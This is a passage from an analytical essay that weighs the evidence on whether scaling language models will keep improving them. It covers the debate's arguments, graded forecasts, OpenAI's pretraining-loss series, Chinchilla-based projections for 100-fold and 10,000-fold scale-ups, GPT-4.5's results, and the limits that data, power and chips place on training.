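2. Models have already passed many levels, including some that critics thought they could not reach.
3. A ceiling is no more likely just above today's models than it was at any of the levels they have passed.

The Believer concludes that a ceiling just above GPT-4 is unlikely. He adds that performance has improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that people should expect the same over the next eight. He does not think this expectation requires a theory of why scaling works, since engineers built steam engines about a century before physicists fully understood thermodynamics.

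He also compares scaling to Moore's law, the decades-long trend toward more powerful computer chips. No law of physics guaranteed that trend, but engineers kept solving the problems that seemed about to end it. Marcus uses the same comparison to argue the opposite in a 2025 Fortune article, where he says that scaling laws are only observations and that Moore's law arguably began to slow about ten years ago.

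Kaplan's compute law covered about eight orders of magnitude of compute, so that figure is fair for loss. The record for abilities is shorter, because by 2023 MMLU scores had been above chance for only the last few orders of magnitude.

### How much the record should change the odds

Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent chance that there is a ceiling somewhere in the next 16 orders of magnitude of compute. If the ceiling is equally likely to fall in any of them, the chance that it falls in a given one is 1/32, or about 3.1 per cent.

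Networks then pass the first eight without reaching a ceiling. This rules out eight of the 16 possible locations. The remaining eight have a combined probability of 8/32, and the chance of no ceiling is still 16/32. These must now add up to one, so

P(ceiling, given that networks passed eight orders) = (8/32) / (8/32 + 16/32) = 1/3

The odds against a ceiling have risen from even to two to one. This strengthens the Believer's case, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the trend will fail within the next eight orders of magnitude. The chance of a ceiling at the next order of magnitude has risen slightly, from 3.1 to 4.2 per cent, because any ceiling must now be in the range that networks have not yet reached.

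The result depends heavily on where the person expected the ceiling to be:

| Expected location of a ceiling, if there is one | Chance of a ceiling at the start | Chance after networks pass eight orders |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at each of the 16 orders | 50% | 33% |
| 90% likely to be in the upper eight | 50% | 47% |
| Certain to be in the upper eight | 50% | 50% |

Someone who always expected scaling to produce common sense but fail at advanced reasoning therefore has almost no reason to change their mind because of the successes so far. The Believer's argument works against people who have no particular view about where scaling will plateau, but to persuade anyone else he has to defend his third premise.

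### Reasons to expect a ceiling just ahead

Many things that grow exponentially at first, such as bacteria in a dish, later level off along an S-shaped curve. The early part of that curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. For the standard S-curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the exponential e^x is less than 1 per cent above the curve five units before the midpoint, 5 per cent above it three units before, and twice as high at the midpoint. Ordinary measurement noise could hide the early differences. Gwern left this possibility open at the end of his 2020 essay, asking whether the decade would bring "sigmoid or singularity?"

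This objection applies to abilities and to investment more than to loss, which follows a power law and has never improved exponentially with compute.

A shortage of data is a more specific reason to reject the third premise. The amount of text people have written does not depend on how well a model of a given size can reason. Small models could not have revealed this limit, because they needed much less text than existed. The Skeptic expected developers to run out of high-quality text in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case that June in "AI scaling myths", subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." In the introduction, quoted in New Savanna's *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024), they point to signs that developers had already reached the limit of high-quality data, and to strong commercial pressure to make models smaller.

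The Believer replies that if the only obstacle is the size of the internet, then a larger internet would have been enough to produce a human-level mind with a fairly simple program. The objection would then refute only the reach claim and not the method claim, which is most of what he wants to establish. He also expects models to generate useful training data for themselves. In 2023 the Skeptic could fairly answer that nobody had shown this working at scale, and that reinforcement learning had only brought out abilities that models already had.

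Narayanan and Kapoor also call the apparent predictability of scaling a misunderstanding of the research. The Skeptic argues that the smooth curves describe next-token prediction, which nobody cares about for its own sake, and do not establish that models are becoming more general. If so, the Believer's eight orders of magnitude measure the wrong quantity. This objection is only partly right, because models trained on the same text with similar losses do get similar test scores. But the connection is loose enough that loss could stay on trend while some important ability stopped improving.

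The order in which models learn abilities gives the Skeptic a reason to expect trouble with long projects, where the Believer expects none. Models first learn what helps most with ordinary text, and hardly any text records everything a person does in a month-long project. The Skeptic argues that models therefore have very few examples of such work to learn from. If so, affordable models may never learn it from text.

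Patel ends with his own estimate, a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware will together produce AGI by 2040 and a 30 per cent chance that the Skeptic is right. He is much less confident than his Believer because he finds the theoretical reasons to expect further scaling murky.

### What each side predicted

The second premise, that models have passed levels critics thought they could not reach, depends on what the critics predicted. The clearest failed prediction is LeCun's. In a 2022 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described someone moving a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves with the table, but LeCun said that even a far more advanced GPT would never learn this, because no text explains it. OpenAI's models soon answered the question correctly. The example had become famous by the time people tested GPT-4 on it,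 so a correct answer was no longer good evidence of physical understanding. The prediction still failed, because LeCun had ruled out any success at all.

Patel adds two examples from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had listed limitations he thought neural networks must have when they represent the rules of language, and at first glance GPT-4 has none of them. He also pointed out failures of common sense in ChatGPT, which GPT-4 corrected about a month later. Patel complains that critics who now explain GPT-4's success by calling the model a huge lookup table did not predict this success.

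In his 2021 draft, Nostalgebraist predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. This forecast is hard to grade because he also expected the models to produce text that looked more and more like the result of abstract reasoning, but the mathematical results of 2026 still count against it.

Marcus's best-known prediction is the title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In his Fortune article he recalls that Altman responded by asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". LeCun, who was then defending deep learning, also mocked him. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after the essay, so the title badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast that progress was about to stop. Marcus's main claim, that scaling alone would not produce AGI, is still unresolved.

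Marcus's record for 2024 is better. In April he argued that language models had reached diminishing returns, seven months before newspapers reported similar worries inside AI companies. He also predicted that the year would bring no massive advance, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and later counted all seven of his 2024 forecasts as correct. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, but in December it announced o3, a reasoning model that scored much higher on the ARC puzzles than earlier models. Whether his forecast of no massive advance was right depends on whether a reasoning model counts as one.

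Forecasters with no stake in the dispute also underestimated progress. In 2021, superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, predicted that the best model would score about 13 per cent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, but the best model scored 50 per cent. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the superforecasters did.

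In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern made forecasts for the next two years, and he later added verdicts to them:

| Forecast | Gwern's later verdict |
|---|---|
| Having models reason in writing and learn from their own best answers will bring further gains | Gains were still continuing in 2025 |
| Transformers will replace older methods for data in tables | Largely true |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them | Not yet proven; researchers shifted to small models |
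| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's model for many kinds of task, may generalize remarkably | Unknown; ChatGPT's success ended the project |
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | His most important wrong prediction |

He also suggested mathematics as a field where something surprising might happen. Based on the Chinchilla result, he predicted that the number of parameters in standard transformers would stop growing at the size of Google's PaLM, which seems at odds with a slogan about ever larger networks.

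Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster who expected rapid progress, described each year from 2022 to 2026 in a scenario he wrote in 2021. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades his predictions:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Nineteen of the 35 detailed forecasts were fully correct, but the share fell from 78 per cent in the first year to 44 per cent in the third.

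Critics' predictions have done worst when they said that networks trained on text could never do some particular thing, and better when they said that gains from pretraining would slow. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust arguments that a particular ability is impossible. They are weaker evidence for the strong hypothesis, because someone who holds the weak hypothesis would also have expected models to keep improving until they reached a problem that needed a new invention.

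### Three apparent plateaus

A plateau here means a range of scale over which larger models do little better than smaller ones. The first candidate was Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. The Skeptic cites an estimate that it used almost five times as much compute as GPT-4, yet it scored about the same on MMLU, BIG-bench and other standard tests. The Believer attributes this to Google not having caught up with OpenAI's algorithms.

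A fivefold increase in compute is modest by the standards of scaling laws. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.18 when developers divide compute well between model size and training data, so five times as much compute lowers it by about a quarter. GPT-4's MMLU score already left little room for improvement, and a small advantage in training method could also have hidden the effect of scale. Equal scores from two companies with different methods are therefore weak evidence of a plateau, though they also don't support the view that more compute reliably produces a better model.

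GPT-4's long lead looked like stronger evidence of a plateau, but it does not establish one. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that no later model has led for as long, and that the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4's rivals spent much of that year building models that could match it. A year without a better model is a plateau only if developers trained much larger models in that time, and there was little public evidence that they had, apart from the estimate for Gemini Ultra.

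The strongest reports of a plateau came in November 2024. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor write that three reports in quick succession, from The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg, upset the industry's belief that scaling would continue for the foreseeable future. The Information, quoted in Garrison Lovely's Obsolete Newsletter, reported that OpenAI had finished training a model called Orion, which improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said it might not be better at coding. Altman had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the previous flagship.

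Reuters, citing three unnamed sources, reported delays and disappointing results at several leading laboratories. It also reported that Sutskever, one of the earliest believers in scaling, now said that results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Employees and researchers suggested that good training data was running out, and that training a new model on text from older ones made it too similar to them.

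Lovely pointed out that Sutskever had left OpenAI to start a company with much less money than its competitors, and so had an interest in saying that size mattered less. People outside OpenAI did not know how much larger Orion was than GPT-4, so they could not tell how much improvement the scaling laws predicted. Lovely thought that returns to pretraining were levelling off, but not that deep learning as a whole had stopped improving. He thought that o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, might offer another way forward if it was not too expensive to run. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

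### Epoch's index and OpenAI's loss

Two series of measurements now cover the period of these reports. Epoch's index tracks what finished models can do. The other series is the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI published in November 2026 and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss measures how well each model predicts code that OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training.

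GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, notes that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. From GPT-5.3 the loss began to fall quickly, and by November 2026 OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. Side by side, the two series look like this:

| Period | Epoch index | OpenAI's loss |
|---|---|---|
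| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Rose from 126 to 154 | Stayed close to 0.91 |
| December 2025 to autumn 2026 | Rose to 167 with GPT-6 Astra | Fell to about 0.76 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Because the loss uses natural logarithms, e^(−loss) is the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token. This probability was 37 per cent for GPT-3.5, 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the model with a loss of 0.76.

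Pretraining loss fell further in less than a year after the end of 2025 than it had in the previous three years. Before that drop, someone who saw only the loss figures could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had reached a plateau. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as confirmation that pretraining had been improving all along but attracted less attention than reinforcement learning. That description fits 2026 but is generous for 2023 to 2025. Zvi attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5, the model behind the gloomy reports of 2024, had improved at prediction, with a loss close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later.

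Epoch's index suggests that overall ability did not stall, although it gives some support to the reports of November 2024. The version of GPT-4o from that month scored 129, only three points more than GPT-4. The full version of o1, which OpenAI released the next month, scored 142, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. So models that answered immediately had improved little in 20 months, but reasoning models then quickly raised the top score. A later section examines why ability rose so much while loss hardly moved.

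Some evidence suggests that the index has been rising faster since late 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 1.3 to 3 times, and relies on models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi says that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change in pace.

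The index has its own weaknesses as evidence about scaling. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 120 times the 4.2 × 10^24 it estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, from December. Yet their scores were nearly the same, at 147.1 for Grok 4 and 146.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and DeepSeek could use methods developed in the five months between the releases, but the comparison shows that a rising index does not by itself measure the gains from scale. As with IQ points, a rise from 126 to 136 also need not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160.

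Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that such scores exaggerate progress because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he reports that OpenAI's models handled much shorter tasks in the company's real research than benchmark trends predict. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of task they could handle also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those trends implied. If he is right, gains in practical usefulness may be slowing while the index keeps rising.

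### Problems with the loss series

The horizontal axis of OpenAI's graph shows dates instead of compute. Raschka says he would like to see the same graph with training compute. Without it, readers cannot tell whether loss stayed flat until 2026 because larger training runs brought little improvement, which would be a plateau in scale, or because OpenAI did not make its runs much larger. The cause of the steep fall is also unclear. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that help with the research, but he does not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

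The test text is also narrow. A developer can improve a model's predictions of code by adding more code to its training data, which may do little for its knowledge of history or medicine. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor measure of how capable GPT-2 and GPT-3 were, given what OpenAI trained them on. The later models may also differ from one another in their training data, though probably less.

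A change of tokenizer could have distorted the flat part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same set of tokens, but OpenAI switched to a larger set with GPT-4o. A larger set usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 10 per cent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model with a loss of 0.82 under the old tokenizer would have a loss of 0.91 under the new one. The switch would then have hidden a real improvement after GPT-4. Zvi mentions the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The switch would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

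The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's set, with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This result makes the recent values more credible and suggests that other developers can reach similar losses, but it does not resolve Ord's concern, because Microsoft used the same small sample of code.

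Even if the loss figures were accurate, their link to ability would be uncertain. Pachocki associates GPT-3.5's loss with fluent conversation, GPT-4's with useful written reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. He writes that a model with a loss of 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results when OpenAI began using it on open mathematical problems. He adds that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Zvi replies that nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time, so the correlation does not show that lower loss caused the mathematical results. PYMNTS reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

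Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. Going from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the recent rate, or about three years at the earlier rate. He gives a loss range but no test for the abilities, so the prediction would be difficult to refute.

A future slowdown in loss might not settle the argument either, because nobody knows the irreducible loss for this code. If it is 0.5, the reducible part has fallen by 37 per cent since GPT-4. If it is 0.7, that part has fallen by 71 per cent. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger increase in intelligence. A believer could therefore take a flat curve as a sign that models had learned nearly all they could from the text, and a sceptic could take it as a sign that scaling had reached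 its limit. Researchers would have to test what the models can do to tell which was right.

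## What a 100-fold or 10,000-fold scale-up would be expected to show

Forecasts about larger models usually start from GPT-4 and multiply its training compute by 100 or 10,000. Scaling laws give a fairly definite prediction of the resulting loss but not of what the new models would be able to do, so forecasters rely on comparisons with earlier scale-ups, above all the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### How large the last step was

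The Believer in *Will scaling work?* points to how much better GPT-4 is than GPT-3 and says this took only a 100-fold scale-up. The real factor was probably smaller. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates it at around 2 × 10^25 operations, about 64 times as much.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
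|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10^21 | 1/10,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1/64 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 100-fold scale-up | 2 × 10^27 | 100 |
| 10,000-fold scale-up | 2 × 10^29 | 10,000 |

The Believer also says that developers could afford a further 10,000-fold increase before the cost reached 1 per cent of world output. The arithmetic is right, but by a small margin. He puts GPT-4's cost at 0.03 per cent of Microsoft's yearly revenue, which was about $212 billion in its 2023 financial year. That is about $64 million, and a 10,000-fold increase would bring it to $640 billion, or 0.6 per cent of a world output of about $105 trillion. If GPT-4 cost $100 million, the share rises to 0.95 per cent. The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that computing never gets cheaper, but it also leaves out staff, experiments and failed runs.

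The Believer notes that societies have spent a larger share of output than this on new technology before, as when British railway investment peaked at 7 per cent of national output in 1847. He also expects better algorithms, post-training and chips to improve performance as much as spending many orders of magnitude more would. One per cent of world output might then buy the performance of a GPT-4 scaled up 100 million times. He admits that such a model could be only slightly better than GPT-4, but sees no reason to expect that.

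### What the loss formula predicts

The Chinchilla formula gives a loss for any number of parameters and tokens. Suppose a developer always uses 20 tokens per parameter, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla. Training N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, or 120 × N² at this ratio. With 2 × 10^25 operations, the developer can train about 410 billion parameters on 8.2 trillion tokens. Each 100-fold increase in compute multiplies both numbers by ten.

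| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss, published constants | Reducible loss, corrected constants | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 0.41 trillion | 8.2 trillion | 0.145 | 0.084 | 14.9% |
| 2 × 10^27 | 4.1 trillion | 82 trillion | 0.073 | 0.037 | 15.7% |
| 2 × 10^29 | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 0.037 | 0.016 | 16.0% |

With the published constants, 100 times the compute halves the reducible loss, and 10,000 times cuts it to a quarter. With the corrected constants, it falls to 44 per cent and 19 per cent of its starting value. The last column gives e^(−loss) under the corrected constants, which would be 16.2 per cent at the irreducible loss.

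Increasing compute 10,000-fold would raise the typical probability by only about one percentage point, but earlier gains are also small on this measure. The corrected formula gives GPT-3 a reducible loss of 0.191 nats and a typical probability of 13.4 per cent. Moving from GPT-3 to the first model in the table cuts the reducible loss to 44 per cent of its value, a reduction of 0.108 nats. The next 100-fold increase would cut it by the same proportion, but the absolute reduction would be less than half as large, at 0.047 nats.

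The reducible loss determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell a person's writing from the model's, if the judge knew exactly how likely each was to produce any given text. When the judge reads something a person wrote, each token shifts the logarithm of the odds towards "human" by the reducible loss, on average. Starting from even odds, the judge needs a shift of ln(100), or 4.6 nats, to reach odds of 100 to 1. With the corrected constants, this takes about 55 tokens for the first model in the table, 125 for the second and 284 for the third. A 10,000-fold scale-up therefore increases the amount of text the judge needs from a sentence or two to a long paragraph.

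These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data. The largest model in DeepMind's fit had 16 billion parameters, and the largest in the table has about 2,500 times as many. The standard error of the irreducible loss is 0.03, which is nearly as large as the second model's reducible loss. The predicted proportions are more reliable than the predicted amounts, because they depend mainly on the two exponents, which Epoch estimated fairly precisely.

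### Gwern's projection for GPT-4

Gwern made a similar calculation in 2020, when GPT-3 was the largest model. He used OpenAI's curve for the GPT-3 family,

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give a loss of 1.73. A hypothetical GPT-4 with 1,000 times the compute would have a loss of 1.24, or 28 per cent less. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved it. If that had brought so much new ability, he asked, what would another 30 per cent or so bring? He did not know, and he knew of nobody who did.

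His comparison with GPT-2 mixes bits and nats. He converted GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 into a loss of log2(10) = 3.32 bits, but OpenAI's scaling work measures loss in nats. The curve is consistent with this, since at GPT-2's compute it gives about 2.2, which is close to ln(10) = 2.30. In nats, loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, a drop of 25 per cent.

Correcting the error strengthens Gwern's argument. He thought the next step would be much smaller than the one that had just impressed him, but it would be slightly larger in proportion. The real GPT-4 differed from the model he imagined. It used 64 times GPT-3's compute, which would put its loss on the same curve at about 1.42.

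In a footnote, Gwern extended OpenAI's curve to human level. He assumed that GPT-3's loss was twice a person's, and found that matching people would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. That is about 7 × 10^29 operations, or 35,000 times GPT-4's compute. He estimated the cost at around $10 trillion in 2020, and called the extrapolation irresponsible. Its main weakness is that the curve has no irreducible loss, so enough compute can always halve the loss. In the Chinchilla formula, about 90 per cent of GPT-3's loss is irreducible, so no amount of compute would halve it.

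### What people expected the gains to bring

According to Epoch AI, a model trained with 2 × 10^29 operations would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeds GPT-2. Epoch suggests the resulting advance might be as drastic as the one from GPT-2's rudimentary text to GPT-4's problem solving.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder extrapolation in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. He expected effective compute, which includes better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow about 100,000-fold within four years.

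Both forecasts assume that equal multiples of compute bring equal gains in ability. If data and parameters stay in balance, equal multiples do cut the reducible loss by nearly equal proportions, but the absolute reductions shrink. Going from GPT-2's compute to GPT-4's removes about 0.35 nats, and going from GPT-4's to 2 × 10^29 operations removes 0.067 nats. The forecasts are reasonable if ability depends on the proportion of reducible loss removed, and far too optimistic if it depends on the absolute amount.

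Gwern gives some reasons to favour a proportional relationship. He noticed that the last small reductions in loss substantially improved the quality of a model's writing. He also cites image models whose scores had almost stopped rising on the task they were trained for, while what they had learned kept becoming more useful for other tasks. These observations come from small models and from a different field, so they are suggestive at best. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, treat the question as open in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They think effective compute could grow 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. If each new ability requires a fixed multiple of effective compute, progress would be steady and fairly slow. If abilities grow in proportion to effective compute, progress would be exponential.

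In a 2025 essay, Toby Ord used the term "scaling paradox" for the fact that AI has improved very fast even though the scaling laws behind the investment show very poor returns. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the total loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Much of that increase comes from counting the irreducible loss, which more compute cannot remove. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving only the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, which is less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord's objection still has force, because each 50-fold increase costs much more than the last, and nobody has shown that each halving is worth as much as the one before.

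Ilya Sutskever was once the best-known believer in scaling. In the November 2025 interview where he spoke of a new age of research, he said that 100 times more scale would certainly make a difference, but that he did not believe it would transform everything. His doubt is mainly about the ability claim, since he did not dispute that larger models would be better.

The Skeptic in *Will scaling work?* thinks the scale required is far out of reach. He says an AI reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 operations, five billion times GPT-4's compute. According to a footnote, this is the scale at which readers could not distinguish a model's writing from a person's over the length of a scientific manuscript. The footnote does not derive the number, but one could calculate such a figure using the ideal judge, because the longer the text that must pass as human, the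 lower the reducible loss has to be.

This kind of estimate is extremely sensitive to its assumptions. At 10^35 operations, the corrected formula gives a reducible loss of 0.0016, and the ideal judge would need about 2,900 tokens to be sure that a model wrote the text. That judge could still identify a full-length paper as the model's work, though a human reader probably could not. If human readers need ten times as much text as assumed, the reducible loss can be ten times higher, and the compute required falls by a factor of about 400,000.

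The test is also stricter than it needs to be, because a model can have recognizable habits of phrasing and still do good science. By 2026, an AI run cited by Genewein and colleagues had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The model's training compute is not public, but the largest training run with a public estimate used one 200-millionth of the Skeptic's 10^35 operations. The Skeptic's figure therefore looks much too high for mathematics, although it was an estimate for pretraining, and these models were also trained with reinforcement learning.

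The compute needed to reach Jakub Pachocki's loss range of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code depends on the irreducible loss, which is unknown. If the irreducible loss is 0.64, the corrected exponents imply that 100 times GPT-4's compute would lower the loss from 0.91 to about 0.76, and 10,000 times would lower it to about 0.69. OpenAI has already reached 0.76, but partly through better methods, so it may have needed much less than 100 times GPT-4's compute.

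### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best public test of a further increase in pretraining. OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering, so its gains over earlier models owed less to reinforcement learning than those of o1 or o3. OpenAI described the model as its largest and most knowledgeable but did not disclose its training compute. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Under the corrected loss formula, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by about a third.

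The clearest gain was in knowledge. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5 per cent correctly, against 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 47 per cent for o1. It still gave false answers to 37.1 per cent of the questions, though OpenAI's other models did so more often. In OpenAI's tests with professional queries, people preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 63 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4 had won 70 per cent of comparisons with GPT-3.5.

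Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, thought the disappointed reactions to GPT-4.5 were odd. In earlier models, ten times the compute had added about 10 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 20 points. That gain was at least as large as past scaling would suggest, though better post-training may have contributed.

GPT-4.5 still looked weak next to reasoning models. It did worse on SWE-bench, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, observed that o1 was better on most problems. He concluded that pretraining was not the best place to spend compute in 2025, but expected it to be again once the easy gains from reasoning had run out.

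GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to run. OpenAI charged $150 per million tokens of output, about 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Altman described it as "a giant, expensive model" and said that OpenAI had too few chips to offer it to all its paying customers at once. OpenAI stopped offering it to developers that July.

Opinions of GPT-4.5's writing differed sharply. Altman said it was the first model that felt like talking to a thoughtful person, and several early users praised its humour and judgement. When Karpathy published five pairs of answers without naming the model behind each answer, most voters preferred the older GPT-4 in four of them, though Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected very rapid progress, moved his median forecast for AGI back to 2028, partly because pretraining seemed to be slowing down.

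The disappointment is easier to understand given that most users compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had spent many months improving, rather than with the GPT-4 of March 2023. The tenfold increase was also only about half the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale. The results are therefore evidence against the expectation that every large increase in pretraining would impress people as GPT-4 had, but they fit the scaling laws reasonably well. OpenAI's later loss figures support this, since they show that GPT-4.5 had become better at prediction.

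### The largest models since

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train. As of September 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. That is about 25 times GPT-4's compute and 1,600 times GPT-3's, more than the 1,000-fold increase over GPT-3 that Gwern had imagined for GPT-4.

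Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said other companies had held back because developers want to be sure of their training method, through many smaller experiments, before they pay for a very large run.

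No leading developer has published the training compute of its 2026 models. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, makes an informal guess that one of them took 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and that it was probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. This would be 65 times GPT-4's compute, almost exactly the ratio between GPT-4 and GPT-3. If the guess is right, a developer has already repeated the increase in compute that started the debate, though with different training methods from GPT-4's.

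### Is there enough text?

A 10,000-fold scale-up that keeps parameters and data in balance needs 100 times as much text, or about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens without duplicates, about 30 times the largest training set known in 2024, and will grow by 50% by 2030. It also cites a high estimate of two quadrillion tokens from Villalobos and colleagues (2024). There is therefore close to enough raw text.

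Much of that text is of poor quality, however. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, leaves out about 85 per cent of the text gathered for it. If developers discarded 80 per cent of the text that may be on the web in 2030, they would have 150 trillion tokens left and would need to train on each more than five times. Images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, but there is little research on whether they would improve a model's language abilities.

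According to the loss formula, a moderate shortage of data would still leave much of the scale-up's benefit. If only 100 trillion tokens were usable, a developer could still spend 2 × 10^29 operations by making the model about eight times larger than the balanced one. With the corrected constants, this would keep about four-fifths of the improvement over the 100-fold model. With DeepMind's published constants, which reflect a fitting error, it would keep only about half. The model would have more than 300 trillion parameters and would be extremely expensive to run. Enlarging it further would achieve little, because nearly all of its remaining reducible loss would come from the lack of data.

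The Skeptic's claim that developers have 100,000 times too little data applies to a training run of 10^35 operations, not 2 × 10^29. A balanced model trained with 10^35 operations would need about 580 quadrillion tokens. A supply 100,000 times smaller would be about 6 trillion tokens, so he must be counting only the best text. The whole indexed web is about 1,000 times too small, which is still a far larger gap than filtering or repetition could close.

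Models could also generate training text. Epoch considers a developer that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its existing one. If the existing model reasons step by step, it may produce text as good as the larger model's, using ten times the usual compute for generation. Generating the whole training set would then take about as much compute as the training, doubling the total. Epoch calls this very speculative. Models trained mainly on other models' output may get worse, and as of 2024 nobody had shown that the method works for pretraining a leading model.

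### Power, chips and money

Epoch's 2024 study also estimated how large a training run each physical limit would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest run (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
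| Delays within the computer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

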